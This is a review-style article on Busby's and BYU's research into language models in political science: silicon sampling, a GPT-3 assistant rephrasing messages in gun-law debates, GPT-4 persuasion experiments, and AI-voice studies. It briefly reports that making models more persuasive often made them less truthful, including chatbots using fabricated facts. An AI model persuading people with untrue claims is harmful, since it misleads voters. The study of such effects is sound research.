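Busby, Gubler and Argyle have tried to get other political scientists to agree on common standards. The American Political Science Association hosted their working group on validation in Vancouver on 13 September 2025. Its topics included disclosure of AI use, choice of model and tests for particular tasks. A roundtable followed in New Orleans in January 2026. The roundtable's announcement, *Generative Language Models in Political Science Research*, from BYU's Social Science and AI Lab, repeats the complaint made in Vancouver that researchers still lack a set of best practices.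 Six months later, *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) also described the norms as still emerging.

The method has nonetheless become a recognised part of the field. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey chapter on political science, treats silicon sampling as one of six main uses of language models. Researchers also partly agree on what it is good for. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend it in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* and consider it ready for pilot and exploratory studies. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska, Sun and Shaw (2026) accept that better prompts and extra training can help with exploration, but stress that these repairs lack the formal statistical guarantees that a confirmatory study needs.

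Newer models still make the old errors. *Beyond the Mean*, a 2026 conference paper on a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, lists skewed averages, the wrong amount of variation and weakened relationships between variables. It tests whether a small pilot sample of real people can correct these errors. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues argue that when a model systematically misrepresents a group, this is an injustice to the group as well as a flaw in the data.

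Another approach is to train a model to imitate people from the start. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) make much the same argument as Lyman and colleagues, that training models to be helpful makes them uniform and too agreeable. They trained a fairly small model on 21.4 million interactions, and it came first or joint first on 8 of 23 simulation tasks, more than any single leading commercial model. Its biggest gains were in conversation and social interaction, so it is less clear how much this approach would improve answers to an opinion survey.

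Busby's focus has shifted from showing that simulation can work to asking how researchers could tell whether it does. In their 2026 essay *AI All The Way Down*, Argyle, Busby and Gubler trace the dispute over silicon samples to a disagreement that better statistics cannot settle, about which feature of human opinion a simulation has to get right. They also worry about research in which one AI system produces the data and another judges its quality, without any human evidence. This concern extends to their own work, since the 2025 alignment study used GPT-4o to code the other models' answers. The team had, however, checked GPT-4o against human coders on 450 answers, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

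## AI in real political conversations, and Busby's public views

### A chat assistant for arguments about guns

In October 2022, Busby and colleagues used GPT-3 to help people who disagreed about gun laws talk to each other. Their partner outside BYU was Chris Bail, a sociologist at Duke University. Bail explained in Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that researchers already know a good deal about what makes conversations on controversial subjects productive.

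Getting people to use this knowledge is the hard part. Trained moderators can teach the techniques, but they reach only a tiny fraction of those who argue online, and people in a heated argument may forget the techniques or not want to use them. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested whether a language model could supply the techniques while a person was typing.

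The researchers wanted people to feel understood, not to make them agree. They expected this to increase democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give political opponents the same hearing and respect one wants for oneself. Busby gave much the same advice in his interview with BYU that month.

The team recruited 1,574 people and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In some pairs, chosen at random, one person got suggestions from GPT-3 on how to reword messages before sending them.

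Here is an invented example. Dana wants stricter laws, and Mark has just written that he keeps a rifle because the nearest police station is half an hour away. Dana types, "That's a ridiculous excuse for letting anyone buy a gun." The message is longer than four words, so the assistant holds it back and offers three alternatives in random order:

- **Restating:** "You want to be able to protect yourself because help is far away. I still don't think just anyone should be able to buy a gun."
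- **Validating:** "I can see that safety matters a lot to you, but I don't think just anyone should be able to buy a gun."
- **More polite:** "I'm afraid I don't find that a good reason to let anyone buy a gun."

Dana can send Mark one of these suggestions, edit it first, or send her original message. The assistant then skips a turn before offering help again. It offers suggestions whatever the tone of the message, so people who are already courteous get them too.

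Participants accepted 1,798 of the 2,742 suggestions, or about two thirds. The polite version made up 40 percent of the accepted suggestions, and the other two made up 30 percent each. The analysis of tone covers 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798, perhaps because the totals count each suggestion once for each partner in the chat. That would not change the acceptance rate.

The rewordings covered the same topics as the originals, with more positive emotion, agreement and acknowledgement. This does not quite prove that they left people's arguments intact. A message about background checks can stay on topic but make its point less firmly, and the rewordings also contained more hedges.

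### What changed, and for whom

After the chat, participants rated how heard and respected they had felt, which the team called conversation quality. They also answered four questions about democratic reciprocity towards people on the other side of the gun debate in general.

The partners of people with the assistant benefited most clearly. When the assistant had stepped in at least once, partners rated conversation quality about 4 percentage points higher than people in the control group did, and their reciprocity was about 2.5 points higher. In full-length chats, the difference in reciprocity was about 6 points. The people who used the assistant did not rate the conversation any better, but their reciprocity rose by nearly as much as their partners'. Perhaps acknowledging an opponent in writing makes people take the opponent more seriously, though the experiment could not test this.

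A treated chat was supposed to last until the assistant had stepped in four times, but only 698 participants (44 percent) were in chats that lasted the full length. The team compared treated and control chats of similar length, because people who keep arguing politely with a stranger may be more tolerant to begin with than the control group as a whole. They worked out how many times the assistant would have stepped in during each control chat, then made separate comparisons of chats long enough for at least one, two, three and four interventions. They also made a comparison that included everyone who entered the chat, however soon they left.

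This method assumes that the assistant did not affect who stayed in the chat. If its interruptions drove away impatient people, those in the long treated chats would be more patient than those in the long control chats, and reciprocity would look higher for that reason alone. The team's checks supported the assumption.

Argyle and colleagues suggest that the effect grew from 2.5 to 6 points because of greater exposure, but they did not randomly assign people to long or short chats. Those who stayed to the end may already have been more responsive to courtesy.

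Opinions on gun policy moved slightly in both groups, and no more with the assistant than without it. The team had predicted this and found it reassuring.

When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the other effects had lasted. The conversations had averaged only 12 messages, and Busby's contact experiments had already shown that a brief encounter does little to improve attitudes towards a whole group. The temporary rise in reciprocity is therefore a fairly good result, but people would probably have to keep using an assistant like this for it to do much good.

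### Persuasion without respect

The chat assistant did not change people's opinions. In May 2024, Busby and six colleagues tried to change them, using GPT-4 to test two popular theories of why some messages persuade better than others (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*).

According to the first theory, a message works better when its author tailors it to the recipient. Political campaigns do this when they microtarget voters, sending each one messages based on their traits and views. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether this helps much.

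The other theory, the elaboration likelihood model, concerns how hard people think about a message. It predicts that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they engage with an argument, for example by asking questions and raising objections.

Both theories are hard to test with human persuaders. Someone who holds a conversation also brings a personality and a social situation, so if the conversation works, it is difficult to tell why. A language model can play the persuader in every version of the experiment, which removes many of these differences. The team compared four approaches:

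| Approach | Format | Used the person's background | Supplied arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | One message | No | Yes |
| Microtargeted | One message | Yes | Yes |
| Direct persuasion | Six-turn chat | Yes | Yes |
| Motivational interview | Six-turn chat | Yes | No |

Motivational interviewing comes from counselling. The interviewer asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons to change, which may avoid provoking them to argue back.

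One experiment, with 1,862 participants, was about immigration. The other, with 1,819, was about the place of teachers' social and political views in school classrooms. The team registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered three policy questions, and GPT-4 then argued against their position or interviewed them about it. GPT-4 could not argue against people with neutral views, so it argued for one side. Control groups read a message or chatted about board games instead. Participants then answered the same questions again.

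Most of the approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the position GPT-4 was promoting. They had a similar effect on people's willingness to vote for a candidate who held that position. Only the motivational interview about immigration had no clear effect.

The generic message, the microtargeted message and direct persuasion did about equally well, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The team had expected the interview to be the strongest and the generic message the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so any advantage of customization or conversation was probably smaller than the theories' supporters expect.

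This counts against common forms of both theories, but it doesn't refute them. The researchers point out that customization might work better if it used information about a person that is harder to obtain, and that a friend talking in person can apply pressure that an online chat can't. A six-turn conversation on a survey site may also not make people think very hard.

The results for democratic reciprocity, which means seeing opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, may matter more to Busby's research on extremism. People's opinions moved closer to their opponents', but in most conditions reciprocity did not increase. It rose only in the two interactive versions of the education experiment, where GPT-4 often produced arguments for tolerance of diversity.

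The chat assistant, by contrast, had raised respect without changing opinions. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that bringing people closer on policy will by itself reduce hostility between them. They also give another reason to question the advice in *The Partisan Next Door* to focus on issues, since GPT-4's messages focused on an issue, immigration, and did not change respect.

### Larger studies of AI persuasion

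Busby's team used only GPT-4 and two issues. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. The models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with information, which accounted for roughly half the variation in persuasiveness across models and methods. That could explain why the motivational interview did poorly, because the team had told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments in it.

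Hackenburg and colleagues also found that methods that made a model more persuasive often made it less truthful. With extra training, small models that anyone can obtain became as persuasive as the leading commercial ones, so the companies that run the largest models could not prevent misuse on their own.

A second team, led by Hause Lin of MIT, studied election campaigns. Thousands of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland debated with a chatbot, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. Argyle wrote the commentary on both studies for the journal *Science*.

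It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a real campaign. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside an experiment. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues also think people's unwillingness to hold long political conversations may limit the effect.

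This objection is weaker if Busby's team is right that one generic message works about as well as a chat, because a campaign could then just send the message. But voters would still have to read it, and the team accepts that the effects might be smaller amid the distractions of ordinary life.

A newer study offers some hope of changing minds and increasing respect at once. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments in which 1,035 American adults chatted with a bot. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than those who chatted about a non-political topic. When the bot also accepted their positions and asked questions, they felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them and were more willing to talk to the other side. This version combined arguments, as in the persuasion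 experiments, with something like the validation in the gun experiment.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) thank Busby and Argyle for comments.

### The Social Science and AI Lab

Much of this work is now based at BYU's Social Science and AI Lab (SAIL). The lab has not published a founding date, but the oldest dated entries on its site, including Busby's profile, are from 29 September 2025. By then, its four senior researchers (Busby, Gubler, Wingate and Argyle) had been publishing together for about three years. By the end of June 2026, the lab also listed Alex Lyman, a doctoral student in computer science, and a dozen other students from fields such as political science, international relations and machine learning.

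The lab studies constructive uses of AI in civic life. When the gun study came out, Wingate had similarly told BYU News that he hoped more BYU students would build "pro-social applications" (*AI-powered chat assistance elevates online conversation quality, BYU study finds*).

One group of projects uses artificial voices. In SAIL's *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male or female voice. The two were equally persuasive overall. However, female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clash with stereotypes about women, while male voices showed no similar drop.

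A test with human speakers would be less clean, because men and women often differ in how they argue as well as in how they sound. The control is still imperfect, because people may respond differently to a woman's voice, and their responses can change what the agent says next.

Busby's role in this experiment is uncertain. The programme of a European political science conference lists the same abstract under the title *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, by Jessica Preece, a BYU political scientist.

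A related pilot study at SAIL examines how a voice's gender, race and accent affect whether listeners find the speaker credible and warm. It could help with a problem in Busby's Wilmette experiment, where the pollsters with an accent also told a different life story. With an artificial voice, a researcher can change the accent without changing the story.

Another project addresses the main weakness of the gun experiment, which was that its effects did not last. SAIL's *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills* treats productive disagreement as a skill people can learn. An AI coach first trains people in evidence-based ways of handling a political argument. They then practise with a second AI agent, so the argument can get heated without risking a real friendship. If the training works, people should be able to handle their next argument without an AI assistant.

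The second agent is also used to evaluate what people have learned. The risk is that someone could get better at arguing with a bot but not with a person. The researchers plan to test whether the skill transfers to conversations with others.

The programme for the 2026 meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association lists the team's paper on the project, "Productive Disagreement as a Skill", with Busby first of six authors. SAIL says in its summary that the training can build confidence and reduce conflict, but the lab has released no figures to support this, and no published results have turned up elsewhere.

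### Busby on AI and democracy

Busby's public comments on AI are mostly about particular studies, and he is generally hopeful that the technology can improve political conversation. He told Nautilus, a science magazine, that people avoid political discussions because they dislike disagreement and don't know how the conversation will go. He thinks an AI assistant could help because it can work on many platforms without anyone having to train moderators and keep them on call. He acknowledged that the gun experiment's effects were modest, but said they were comparable to the effects found in other conversation experiments.

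Busby overstated one benefit of the assistant when he told the magazine that both people had a better experience in chats where one of them used it. In the published results, only the partners of those using the assistant rated the conversation more highly.

Busby also stressed that the team deliberately avoided swaying anyone's opinion. "We wanted this to be about improving people's experiences with disagreement", he said. Gubler similarly told BYU that AI can improve disagreement and democracy without forcing everyone to hold the same political views.

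In October 2023, Busby pointed out a drawback of this neutrality to The Daily Universe, BYU's student newspaper, saying that generative AI always brings "the possibility of unforeseen consequences". The team had worked hard to stop the assistant from changing anyone's political stance, so the assistant did not correct misinformation that participants passed to each other. A false claim about gun deaths, for example, could reach the other person in friendlier and perhaps more convincing words.

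An assistant that corrected such claims would have to decide what is true about guns, and many users would then stop seeing it as neutral. Busby has not said publicly how he would settle this.

His other warnings, about misuse and research ethics, came with the research on silicon samples.

Searches on Busby's name found no public statement by him on AI regulation, catastrophic risk, or alignment in the sense of keeping very capable AI systems under human control. (The 2025 alignment paper he co-wrote was about simulated respondents.) He may have commented on these topics somewhere, since the searches did not target each one.
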